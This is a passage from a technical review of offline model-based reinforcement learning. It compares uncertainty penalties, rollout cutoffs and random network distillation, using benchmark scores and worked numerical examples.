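These returns are averages, and the unpenalized jumping policies had a standard deviation of 5,625 across six runs, so some worked and others failed badly. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the penalty, since unpenalized MBPO averaged 2,971 on the same task. In both tasks, Yu and colleagues also used random actions in the simulated rollouts instead of the policy's own, because this worked better. This gave the policy less opportunity to steer the rollouts into the simulator's errors.

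On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, the average return was almost the same with the penalty (6,406) as without it (6,409), though the unpenalized runs varied much more. Using the true error as the penalty raised the return by only 9%. Yu and colleagues take the small gaps between their penalty and the true-error one as a sign that their estimate is good. MOPO fell short of the best runs in the datasets when the four-legged robot had to run at 60 or 90 degrees. It averaged 841 and −503, while those runs earned 1,954 and 839.

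### How well six penalties match the real error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties directly with the simulators' errors on HalfCheetah and Hopper. This comparison tests whether a penalty is high where the errors are large, which final returns do not show.

In their first test, they trained simulators on one dataset and measured errors on other datasets for the same robot. In the second, they looked for errors that a policy exploits. They trained policies inside the learned simulators with no penalty, kept the five whose simulated return most exceeded their real return, and recorded rollouts from them. They then loaded each recorded state and action into the real physics simulator and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

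The table gives rank correlations between penalty and squared error. A value of 1 means both rank the steps in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two simulators' predictions | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
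| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the simulators' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one simulator from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The whole-ensemble measures, which combine predicted spread with disagreement, did slightly better than MOPO's penalty. The two lowest-ranked measures were nearly useless in most tests. On HalfCheetah, the best correlation fell from 0.82 on ordinary data to 0.61 on the exploiting policies. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties still need work on the errors that arise in training.

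Even the second test probably overstates how well the penalties work, because the exploiting policies were trained without a penalty and had no reason to look for states where the penalty was too low.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties detect simulator error or distance from the data, using each penalty to pick out the worst 10% of steps by each measure. The ensemble standard deviation ranked one of these steps above an ordinary step about 90% of the time for prediction error and 79% of the time for distance from the dataset. Detecting error better than distance is partly an advantage, because a simulator can be accurate in unfamiliar places, and the policy can then learn from them safely.

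Errors along a rollout tended to come in spikes, and the simulator often recovered afterwards. This supports MOPO's approach of subtracting a penalty and continuing the rollout, whereas MOReL, a method from the same year, ends the rollout once uncertainty crosses a threshold.

### How much tuning changes the ranking

Yu and colleagues had mostly tried only the values 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length h. Lu and colleagues reran MOPO with the published settings and got an average D4RL score of 34.2. The average rose to 49.0 when they used the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, 20-step rollouts and a rule that adjusts λ automatically, with the same settings for every dataset. It reached 65.2 when they searched separately for each dataset over the type of penalty, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks. Some of the MOPO researchers had developed a successor, COMBO,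 without uncertainty estimates, which they considered unreliable. It averaged 64.1. Lu and colleagues thought it unclear whether COMBO's advantage over MOPO came from poor uncertainty estimates, implementation details or something deeper.

The search chose whole-ensemble measures for nine datasets and MOPO's own penalty for the other three, even though that penalty correlated less well with the error. On Hopper medium-expert, it kept MOPO's penalty but raised λ from 1 to 39, the rollout length from 5 to 43 and the number of networks from 7 to 12. The score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. The original penalty seems to have been too small, rather than unable to detect the errors, since the same measure worked at a larger scale. However, the longer rollouts and additional networks may also have contributed to the improvement.

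A penalty can also rank steps well by model error and still train a poor policy. The ensemble variance never did well on Hopper, although it correlated with the error almost as strongly as the standard deviation did. The variance did better on HalfCheetah. Squaring the standard deviation to get the variance makes the largest penalties far larger relative to the rest, which changes how strongly the penalty discourages moderate risks.

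The best settings varied widely, with λ between 0.2 and 39 and rollouts of 5 to 47 steps. Lu and colleagues leave evaluating policies without access to the environment to future work, so Fu and colleagues' objection to tuning applies to the 65.2 result. On expert data for a simulated hand that must manipulate a pen, the tuned version scored 50.6, up from 15.1 for MOPO, but conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without a learned simulator, scored 107.0.

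### Penalties near the edge of the data

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that penalties are inaccurate in cliff regions, which they define as places where the density of the data changes sharply, for example because a robot's joint cannot bend further. This inaccuracy matters most when the best behaviour lies close to the edge.

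The test uses a point that moves on a plane. It starts near the origin, can move up to 0.05 along each axis per step, and earns more reward the closer it is to the goal at (0.2, 0.4). The data evenly fill a square whose sides lie 0.5 from the origin, with none outside it, so the goal is only 0.1 from the edge of the data.

Liu and colleagues compared three penalties: MOBILE's, which uses the simulators' disagreement about values; Count-MORL's, which uses estimated data density; and their own. They tried eight penalty strengths between 0.25 and 2. When the penalty was weak, all three policies left the square. With stronger penalties, the policies trained with the first two stayed inside but also stayed away from the goal. Only their own penalty produced a policy that took the best path.

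That penalty is the squared size of the gradient of the logarithm of the data density. The gradient is zero inside an evenly filled square and very large at its edge, so the penalty rises sharply at the boundary. The method, ScorePen-MORL, estimates the gradient with a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise from data, and subtracts the penalty from the value targets of simulated transitions.

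Liu and colleagues did not include MOPO in the test on the plane, so the evidence that cliffs hurt MOPO comes only from benchmark scores:

| Method | D4RL average, 12 datasets | NeoRL average, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| ScorePen-MORL | 82.0 | 67.0 |

The D4RL scores use a later version of the datasets than Lu and colleagues used, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. NeoRL's data come from more cautious policies and cover fewer situations. On its medium-quality Hopper data, MOPO scored 1.0 and ScorePen-MORL 90.9. This fits the explanation, since narrow data have more edges relative to their interior, but MOPO could also have failed because its λ was badly tuned. Adding the new penalty to MOBILE raised its D4RL average only from 80.0 to 81.2, below the 82.0 the new penalty reached alone. The test on the plane is stronger evidence for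 the cliff problem than these averages.

The new penalty, on the density gradient, also measures something different from simulator error. It would discourage the policy from going just past an edge in the data even if the simulator predicts well there.

### Beliefs over simulators

Two methods from 2026 drop the fixed penalty at each state and action. They treat the simulator as uncertain and keep a belief (a set of weights over many candidate simulators) that changes as the policy trains.

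The first, PhyB, comes from *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. It draws N simulators from a larger pool and uses each to predict the next state for a given action. It keeps the k simulators whose predicted next states have the lowest values and averages those values, giving more weight to lower ones. For example, suppose the states predicted by five simulators have values of 100, 300, 310, 320 and 400, k is 2, and the weighting parameter is 100. The two lowest values get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the average is 124.

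PhyB applies pessimism to values rather than predicted states. If the simulators disagree about the position of an arm that has no effect on future reward, MOPO's disagreement variant would penalize that disagreement and PhyB would not. Increasing k makes PhyB less pessimistic, and increasing N makes it more pessimistic on average.

PhyB's bound on the average overestimate is still informative only if the ensemble almost certainly contains the real dynamics, or something very close to them. The bound has two terms, one that depends on the probability δ that the real dynamics are missing from the ensemble and one that grows with the logarithm of k. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the first term can be as large as 1,960 times the maximum reward, while no return can exceed 100 times that reward. If all the simulators predict that a falling robot keeps running, then so do the k most pessimistic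 ones. PhyB reportedly achieves state-of-the-art results on D4RL and on tasks with random dynamics, using fixed settings.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the uncertainty penalty. Its method, PSPO, starts with equal weights on all simulators and then gives more weight to those that agree with the current Q-function. For a batch of states and actions, it computes each simulator's Bellman target and the average squared difference F between that target and the Q-function's estimate. A simulator's weight is proportional to exp(−βF), where β sets how strongly agreement counts. The policy trains on rollouts from simulators drawn with these weights. A KL penalty toward a reference policy and a limit on the size of each update keep the policy from straying too far.

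The weights depend on the Q-function, which may be wrong. Suppose the Q-function's value for an action is 400. One simulator predicts that the robot keeps running, which gives a target of 400, and another correctly predicts a fall, which gives 250. The first has F = 0 and the second F = 22,500, so the wrong simulator gets almost all the weight unless β is tiny. Real transitions might correct the Q-function for actions in the dataset, but not for unfamiliar ones.

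Lin and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, repeated updates settle on a belief, a Q-function and a policy that are consistent with each other. All three can be consistent and still inaccurate. Lin and colleagues note that updating the belief can lower the return even when the policy update raised it. They report better scores than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

### The same penalty on real robots

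Other researchers have kept MOPO's method of subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward and improved the uncertainty estimate. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, used this approach to train walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and Unitree G1, a humanoid.

Their simulator takes the last 32 steps as input and learns to predict eight steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in. One shared recurrent network feeds five prediction heads. The penalty is the variance of the heads' average predictions, so it measures disagreement and leaves out the randomness that each head predicts. Because the heads share most of the network, an error in the shared part can affect all five predictions. The policy trains with PPO, the most common training algorithm in legged robotics, on rollouts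 of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. In a test on ANYmal D, disagreement rose with prediction error as rollouts got longer.

With the penalty strength λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the simulator but collided with things or failed to walk on the real dynamics. At 2.0 or above, the robots mostly stood still. A value of 1.0 worked on both robots.

Li and colleagues then measured real-world performance on ANYmal D with different mixtures of data from a conventional physics simulator and data from the robot itself:

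| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained online in a carefully tuned physics simulator scored 0.88. Li and colleagues believe this is the first time an offline method with an uncertainty penalty has controlled full-scale robots. They give no comparable real-world scores for the humanoid.

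The improvement comes from the training algorithm as well as the penalty. In simulated walking tasks, a version with the same learned simulator and penalty but MOPO's original training algorithm did much worse than the PPO version. The drop from 0.91 to 0.59 as real data replaced simulated data shows that the dataset's contents matter too. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of risky moments, such as falls, in the real recordings, which leaves the learned simulator with few examples of how a fall begins.

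## MOReL: ending the episode instead of subtracting a penalty

Under MOPO's penalty, a policy still enters an uncertain region if the simulator predicts enough reward there. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), another offline method, prevents this. It sorts every combination of state and action into known and unknown. A policy that tries an unknown one moves to a halt state, which it can never leave and where every step brings a very low reward. The policy therefore never collects the reward the simulator predicts beyond that point.

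### The detector and the halt state

Kidambi and colleagues train four simulators on the same dataset, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. Write f_i(s, a) for the next state that simulator i predicts. The detector computes the largest distance between any two predictions:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown. Because the formula takes a maximum, one outlying prediction can be enough to exceed the threshold. For example, if the four simulators predict that a robot's next speed will be 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 3.4, the disagreement is 1.5, even though three of the predictions are nearly equal. If all four simulators make the same error, they produce no disagreement, so the detector treats the step as known.

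To set the threshold, Kidambi and colleagues compute the disagreement for every recorded state and action, then take the mean μ plus β standard deviations σ, or μ + βσ. They try values of β from 0 upward in steps of 5, stopping where the threshold reaches the largest disagreement in the dataset. For example, with a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a maximum of 2.7, the candidates are 0.2, 0.7, 1.2, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.7. A threshold of 0.2 would reject a large share of the dataset, while 2.7 would accept all of it.

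In practice, the rollout ends at the first unknown step, and the policy receives the lowest reward in the dataset minus an offset of 30, 50, 100 or 200. The reward has to be this low because ending a rollout early can otherwise benefit the policy. If a robot would receive a reward of -1 per step for another 100 steps, stopping with a reward of 0 gives it a higher total than continuing, and the policy would learn to seek out unknown states.

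MOReL's rollouts are also much longer than MOPO's. In their main experiments, Kidambi and colleagues train the policy on episodes of 400 or 500 steps, while MOPO's rollouts on the D4RL running tasks last at most 5. A policy can drift far from the data in 400 steps, so MOReL relies heavily on the detector.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theory behind MOReL bounds how much the altered simulator can overestimate a policy's return. If rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax and the halt state gives a reward of −Rmax at every step, halting never makes a policy look better than it is, because no real continuation could be worse. Overestimation can then come only from errors in the known region.

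There, the theory requires the total variation distance between the simulated and real next states to be at most α. This means that one can draw the two next states together so that they differ with probability at most α. Once they differ, the two returns can drift apart by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). Adding up the chance of a first difference over all steps gives

return with halting − true return ≤ 2γRmax α/(1 − γ)²

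plus a term for errors in the starting state, which is ignored here. The bound holds for every policy, so it also covers the one that training selects.

Halting can also make a policy look worse than it is. Let T be the step at which the policy would first take an unknown action in the real environment. Halting there lowers the policy's estimated return by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ) times the average of γ^T. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, this bound is 73 if the best policy leaves the known region at step 100, but only 1.3 if it leaves at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that on some tasks every offline algorithm has a loss almost as large as this bound.

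The theorem counts a state and action as "known" only if the simulator's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Kidambi and colleagues stress that this depends on what can be guaranteed, so the detector may reject places where the simulator is accurate, but it must not accept places where the error exceeds α. Their working detector replaces the guarantee with a test of whether four simulators disagree by less than a tuned threshold, and the theorem does not cover places where all four make the same error.

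The constants in MOReL's bound are as unusable as MOPO's. With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound allows an overestimate of 198, although every return lies between −100 and 100. Reducing the bound to about 2 requires α = 0.0001. As with MOPO, the total variation distance is 1 everywhere on the benchmark robots, so a detector that followed the definition would reject every state.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward function and uses a set of known states and actions that is easier to construct than MOReL's original set.

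### Soft and hard rules on the same example

Suppose a policy can take a safe option that pays 3 or enter a region with an uncertain reward. A soft rule subtracts λu from the predicted reward, with λ = 5. A hard rule halts the policy if u is above 0.8, and halting is worth far less than 3. The table compares the two rules on three regions.

| Region | Predicted reward | True reward | Uncertainty u | Score under the soft rule | Score under the hard rule |
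|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated, high uncertainty | 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 7 | halt |
| Overrated, moderate uncertainty | 12 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Accurately predicted, high uncertainty | 9 | 9 | 1.0 | 4 | halt |

In the first region, the soft penalty is too small. It lowers the predicted reward to 12 − 5 = 7, which is still more than 3, so the policy enters and earns nothing. Keeping it out would take a λ above 9. The hard rule keeps the policy out, and would do so even if the simulator predicted a reward of 1,200.

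Both rules fail in the second region. The soft rule leaves a score of 9.5, and the hard rule leaves the full 12, because the uncertainty of 0.5 is below the threshold. Termination stops the policy from exploiting an outweighed penalty but not a blind spot, where it gives the policy a slightly stronger incentive to enter than the soft rule does. A threshold of 0.4 would end episodes in this region, but also in every accurately predicted region with an uncertainty between 0.4 and 0.8.

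In the third region, the policy misses a real gain under the hard rule because it takes the safe option, worth 3. The simulator correctly predicts a reward of 9 there. The soft rule lowers the score to 4, which is still above 3, so the policy enters and gains 6 over the safe option.

Training with a hard rule also gives the policy a new target, because a disagreement of 0.79 carries no penalty while 0.81 ends the episode with a large loss of reward. The policy can stay just below the threshold for a whole rollout. The soft rule would still subtract 3.95 from the reward for each step with a disagreement of 0.79.

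### MOReL's results

To test whether the halt state matters, Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in the same kind of simulator without it. These policies did about as well as earlier offline methods at first, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d their real return fell quickly after a few hundred policy updates, which suggests that they were exploiting the simulator. With the halt state, the real return rose almost steadily, and the simulated return never substantially exceeded it.

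This is good evidence that a suitable threshold can prevent exploitation, but weaker evidence that anyone can find one offline, because Kidambi and colleagues set MOReL's parameters by running policies in the real environment. Doing so tends to rule out thresholds that let the policy exploit the simulator.

On D4RL, MOReL's average score across 12 datasets was 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for conservative Q-learning. Lu and colleagues point out that MOReL's scores come from a later version of D4RL with better data, which explains part of the gap. MOReL and MOPO also used different algorithms to train the policy.

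### One uncertainty score used both ways

Comparing a penalty with a cutoff is easier when both use the same measure of uncertainty, as in *SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). *SUMO* measures uncertainty by distance from the dataset rather than by disagreement. It joins the state, the action and the predicted next state into one vector, finds the nearest recorded transition, and takes the logarithm of one plus the distance between them.

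This score can be high even where all the simulators agree, so it can catch errors they share. On six datasets, its average rank correlation with the simulator's true error was 0.83 when it included the predicted next state and 0.63 when it did not, presumably because a bad prediction is often a state that no recorded robot reached. But the score measures distance from the data, so it can miss an error close to the data and reject an accurate prediction far from it.

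Across 15 D4RL datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.83 for SUMO and 0.71 for MOReL's largest disagreement. Both figures are probably too high because they come from policies trained without any penalty, as in Lu and colleagues' work.

Qiao and colleagues then put the score into existing methods. In MOPO, it replaces the penalty on the reward. In AMOReL, their adaptation of MOReL, a rollout stops when the score exceeds a threshold, which is the highest score of any recorded transition multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. AMOReL trains its policy with the same algorithm as MOPO and gives no low reward at the cutoff. The averages over the 15 datasets were:

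| Method | Treatment of uncertainty | With its original score | With SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | subtracts it from the reward | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| MOReL | halts the policy | 70.7 | 75.1 |
| AMOReL | stops the rollout | 72.2 | 80.3 |
| MOBILE | subtracts it from the value target | 85.6 | 88.2 |

With the same uncertainty score, stopping the rollout beat penalizing the reward by 11 points on average and did better on 13 of the 15 datasets. This favours cutoffs, but MOBILE, which uses a soft penalty on values, outperformed both versions of AMOReL. Although SUMO was the better uncertainty score overall, AMOReL and MOReL each did worse with it on 5 of the 15 datasets.

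### Combining a penalty with a cutoff

Stopping a rollout without assigning a low reward is a weaker rule than MOReL's. The policy gets no simulated experience past the cutoff, but nothing lowers the value of the action that led there. In the example above, the policy would compare the safe 3 with the Q-function's output for the unknown region, which could be 12.

MoMo, a method by Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, handles this by using a cutoff and a penalty together. It trains one simulator, plus a second network that gives each state and action a certainty M between 0 and 1. Training raises M on recorded actions and lowers it on random ones. MoMo then uses M in three places:

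- The value target includes log M for the next action, which subtracts about 0.5 if M is 0.6 and 4.6 if M is 0.01.
- The policy maximizes Q + log M, which keeps it close to recorded actions.
- A rollout stops when the product of the certainties so far falls below a threshold, 0.95 for the running robots. If every step has a certainty of 0.99, the product is 0.951 after five steps and 0.941 after six, so the rollout stops at the sixth.

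Because the threshold applies to the product, many slightly unfamiliar steps can together end a rollout, even if no single step would have ended it. MOReL tests each step separately.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt removed the penalty from the value target and kept the other two parts. The average score on 12 D4RL datasets dropped from 80.9 to 70.7. The score on Hopper medium-replay fell from 104.0 to 68.1, while the scores on the HalfCheetah and Hopper random datasets rose slightly. So overestimated values still hurt performance, even with a strict cutoff and a policy held near the data.

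Lowering the cutoff from 0.95 toward 0.80 reduced scores on datasets of mixed quality, even with the penalty in place. A lower cutoff allows longer rollouts through less familiar states, and Srinivasan and Knottenbelt explain that their certainty network cannot judge actions well in states far from the dataset. The cutoff keeps the policy in states where the penalty is still reliable.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* similarly combines termination with a penalty. It scores how plausible a predicted transition is and ends the rollout if even the most plausible next state scores too badly. Otherwise, it subtracts the simulators' disagreement about values. Beyond the cutoff, the method sets the value to zero, which is pessimistic only if real values there are positive. Its D4RL average of 80.8 is barely above the 80.0 it lists for MOBILE,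 which uses only a penalty.

A cutoff can also be used while training the simulator, before any policy exists. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does this for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, then trains policies with the penalized method that Li and colleagues used on the same robot. Its simulator stayed coherent over predictions of 160 steps, while one trained with a fixed rollout length of 8 steps broke down. Yet the policies trained in the two simulators showed no clear difference. Raising λ narrowed the gap between predicted reward and reward in a physics simulator, but it also lowered predicted reward.

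### What a hard cutoff costs

The threshold is hard to set without real trials. For each robot, Kidambi and colleagues tuned β separately for each type of data while keeping every other parameter the same, so Fu and colleagues' objection to tuning applies here too. MoMo is better in this respect because it uses one pair of settings for all the running tasks and another for all the simulated-hand tasks.

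A threshold on the largest disagreement also depends on the number of simulators, because more simulators make an extreme pair more likely. If the predictions for one quantity are independent and normally distributed, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 2.06 standard deviations with 4 simulators and 3.26 with 12. Lu and colleagues found that the largest disagreement shifted in this way, while the standard deviation of the whole ensemble hardly changed. MOReL recomputes its threshold from the dataset, which corrects for some of the shift, but the best β may still change.

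False alarms matter more for a cutoff than for a penalty. Lu and colleagues used MOReL's measure to pick out the steps with the largest simulator errors. Its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are correctly flagged, averaged over possible thresholds, was 0.54 for the worst 10% of steps and 0.26 for the worst 1%. Many of the other flagged steps may still have had large errors, but some would have been usable. A soft penalty makes a usable step less attractive, whereas a cutoff also removes everything that could have followed it. This does harm when the simulator would have recovered after a brief error.

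This drawback may explain MOReL's weaker results on HalfCheetah, though nobody has tested this directly. MOReL scored below MOPO on all four HalfCheetah datasets in D4RL, despite training on better data, and above MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets. In Kidambi and colleagues' tests, it also fell short of the best earlier method on all five HalfCheetah datasets. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, but HalfCheetah episodes continue, so mistakes there are easier to recover from and avoiding every unknown state helps less.

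A very strict cutoff can remove the benefit of learning a simulator. If MoMo's threshold is 1, rollouts may only reproduce the recorded behaviour, so Srinivasan and Knottenbelt expect the method to perform like its version without a simulator. On the running tasks, adding simulated data improved on that version by an average of 21.5%.

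## Random network distillation as a penalty on unfamiliar actions

MOPO and MOReL both train an ensemble of simulators. Random network distillation (RND) needs no simulator and computes an uncertainty score with only two networks. Researchers first used this score to reward agents for exploring, then tried subtracting it as a penalty to keep offline policies near their data. Policies trained with the penalty performed poorly, and two research groups disagreed about why.

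### Copying a random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start from a network with random weights that never change, called the target. A second network, the predictor, learns to give the same outputs as the target on the data collected so far. The score of an input x is the squared difference between them:

u(x) = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

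For example, if the target outputs (0.4, −1.1) on a familiar input and the predictor outputs (0.4, −1.0), the score is 0.01. If the target outputs (2.0, 0.3) on an unfamiliar input and the predictor outputs (0.5, 0.8), the score is 2.5. The target's outputs are meaningless and only give the predictor something to learn where it has examples.

Using a randomly initialized network as the target avoids a problem with other prediction errors. An agent rewarded for failing to predict its next observation could get stuck watching television static, because static never becomes predictable. The target network's output is deterministic, and a predictor with the same architecture can represent it, so the remaining error comes mostly from a lack of data.

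Burda and colleagues note that their method would fail if a sufficiently powerful training algorithm found a predictor that copied the target on every input, because the score would then be zero everywhere. To test whether this happens in practice, they trained the predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so ordinary gradient training had not copied the target everywhere. The experiment used only one dataset, so it does not prove that the problem never occurs.

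Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that for infinitely wide networks, half of RND's average squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks. An RND score with 32 outputs would then behave like the variance of 33 networks. In this limit, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on their labels, so the score cannot detect a wrong value estimate for a well-covered action. If the result carries over to real networks, RND can replace an ensemble using less compute, but it will miss the same errors. The gap between the two measures shrank with network width in a small simulation, but Zanger and colleagues leave the theory of finite networks open.

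### From bonus to penalty

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) proposes subtracting an exploration bonus instead of adding it. Without a simulator, the penalized reward r − λu(s, a) is computed only for recorded actions a. Their scores u(s, a) are near zero, so penalizing the reward would change almost nothing. The unfamiliar action is a′, which the policy picks in the next state, so the penalty belongs in the value target. MOPO can penalize the reward because its simulated steps already contain the policy's own actions.

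Rezaeifar and colleagues also connect this penalty to the KL penalty. Suppose a reference policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−λu/τ), where u is the score and τ is positive. Then τ times the KL divergence from this reference equals the policy's average λu, minus τ times its entropy (a measure of how varied its actions are), plus a term that does not depend on the policy. If some action in each state has a score of zero, only the average λu remains as τ approaches zero. An error in the score therefore acts like an error in the reference policy. If an unfamiliar action's score is wrongly low, the reference policy gives that action too much probability, as if it were typical of the data.

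### The dispute over separation

A useful score is low on recorded actions and high on others. Rezaeifar and colleagues tested RND's scores by replacing each recorded action with a random action, the same action plus random noise, or an action recorded in a different state. On the medium-quality Walker2d data, RND gave the replacements much the same scores as the recorded actions. Policies trained with the RND penalty also did poorly.

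They suggested that RND works better with images and a small set of possible actions. They replaced it with a network that learns to compress and reconstruct recorded actions, using the reconstruction error as the penalty, and this separated the actions more clearly. The resulting method averaged 50.3 on 12 D4RL running datasets, compared with 52.3 for conservative Q-learning. On 12 datasets for the simulated hand, it averaged 42.6, compared with 40.3 for conservative Q-learning.

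Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues repeated the test on the same Walker2d data in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) and got a very different result. RND separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 Q-functions did. They did not test actions recorded in other states, which may be harder to detect because each one is normal for the robot in some situation.

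Nikulin and colleagues searched the earlier team's public code for an explanation and found one difference, a predictor with two fewer layers than the target. A predictor that is too small may fail to copy the target even on recorded actions. Its error is then high everywhere and no longer separates familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. They do not treat this explanation as settled, because the earlier paper does not list the RND settings behind its published results.

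A predictor can also be too large. Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes copied it even on unfamiliar actions, a problem Burda and colleagues had raised but thought unlikely in practice. Nikulin and colleagues therefore made the two networks similar in size.

### A penalty that the policy could not lower

Better separation did not produce good policies. When Nikulin and colleagues joined the state and action into one input vector for RND and used the score as a penalty, the policies still scored below conservative Q-learning on Hopper and Walker2d. They suspected that training could not move the policy toward actions with a low penalty.

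To test this, they removed the Q-function and trained the policy only to minimize the penalty, apart from a term that rewards varied actions. Recorded actions have the lowest penalties, so a policy that succeeded would imitate the data. They ran the test on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with several ways of combining state and action inside the target network.

With every design except one, the penalty on the policy's actions stayed far above its level on recorded actions. The distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones sometimes even grew during training. The exception was feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which lets the state control how the network processes the action. The action passes through the network's layers, and the state sets a scale and a shift for the resulting features h:

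new features = scale(s) × h + shift(s)

If h is (1, −2), a state with scale (0.5, 3) and shift (1, 0) turns it into (1.5, −6), while a state with scale (2, 1) and no shift turns it into (2, −2). When the target network used FiLM, the policy reduced the penalty and learned to imitate the data.

A toy problem suggests why. Nikulin and colleagues used four states and two-dimensional actions, with the recorded actions for each state filling a square in a different corner. They plotted the direction in which the penalty falls fastest from each point. With joined inputs, the directions were noisy and pointed toward the recorded actions only from close by. With FiLM, they were smooth and pointed to the correct corner from everywhere. Nikulin and colleagues do not draw general conclusions from this plot, but suspect something similar might happen in problems with many more dimensions.

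A poor final score cannot distinguish this failure from exploitation, but two measurements together can:

| Penalty on the policy's actions | Distance from recorded actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| low | small | the penalty works |
| low | large | the policy may be in a blind spot |
| high | large | the policy cannot lower the penalty, or something outweighs it |

Every design except FiLM produced a high penalty and a large distance. These designs failed at optimization, because a better set of actions existed and gradient training did not reach it. The penalty was correctly high, so the failure was not a blind spot, which would require a wrongly low penalty. Nor did a predicted value outweigh the penalty, since there was no Q-function.

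Exploitation leaves the Q-function's values too high, whereas a policy stuck on penalized actions makes them too low because the penalty enters every Bellman target. Raising λ is the usual response to an outweighed penalty, but in the second case it would lower the values further without giving the policy a better direction to follow.

### SAC-RND and its scores

The full method, SAC-RND, adds the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside two Q-functions. Nikulin and colleagues subtract λu from both the value target and the policy's objective. The target network uses FiLM. They train the predictor first, then freeze it for the three million updates of policy training.

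SAC-RND averaged 85.2 on 18 D4RL running datasets, compared with 73.6 for conservative Q-learning and 16.2 for SAC without a penalty. EDAC, which uses up to 50 Q-functions, also averaged 85.2. On six AntMaze datasets, SAC-RND averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for MSG, another ensemble method, and 50.6 for conservative Q-learning. A million updates took about 20 minutes with SAC-RND and 424 minutes with SAC using 500 Q-functions.

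These results depend on tuning. Nikulin and colleagues picked λ separately for each running dataset, with values from 0.1 to 25. By their analysis, getting satisfactory results in all domains requires trying at least five policies in the real environment.

### Inconsistent scores and an empty ring

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, criticize RND for what they call bonus inconsistency. Before training, RND's score varies between inputs only because the networks' weights are random. After long training, it barely distinguishes inputs that appear often in the data from those that appear rarely.

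Their method, DRND, uses several random targets. Each time an input comes up in training, the predictor must match one target picked at random, so its best output is the average of the targets picked so far. This average gets closer to the mean of all targets, μ, as the number of visits n grows. If f is the predictor's output and v is the variance among the targets, then

(f² − μ²) / v

equals 1/n on average. For example, let two targets output 1 and 3, so that μ = 2 and v = 1. After one visit, the predictor outputs 1 or 3, and the formula gives −3 or 5. The average is 1, as it should be, but each estimate is far off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unreliable for small n, and combine it with the squared distance between f and μ.

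In a test on 100 random datasets, the DRND score matched the ideal of 1/√n more closely than the RND score did, with a KL divergence of 0.048 instead of 0.095. But this counting argument applies to inputs in the dataset. For an action that never appears there, n is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. The predictor extrapolates on these actions, just as in RND, and they are the ones for which the penalty is most needed.

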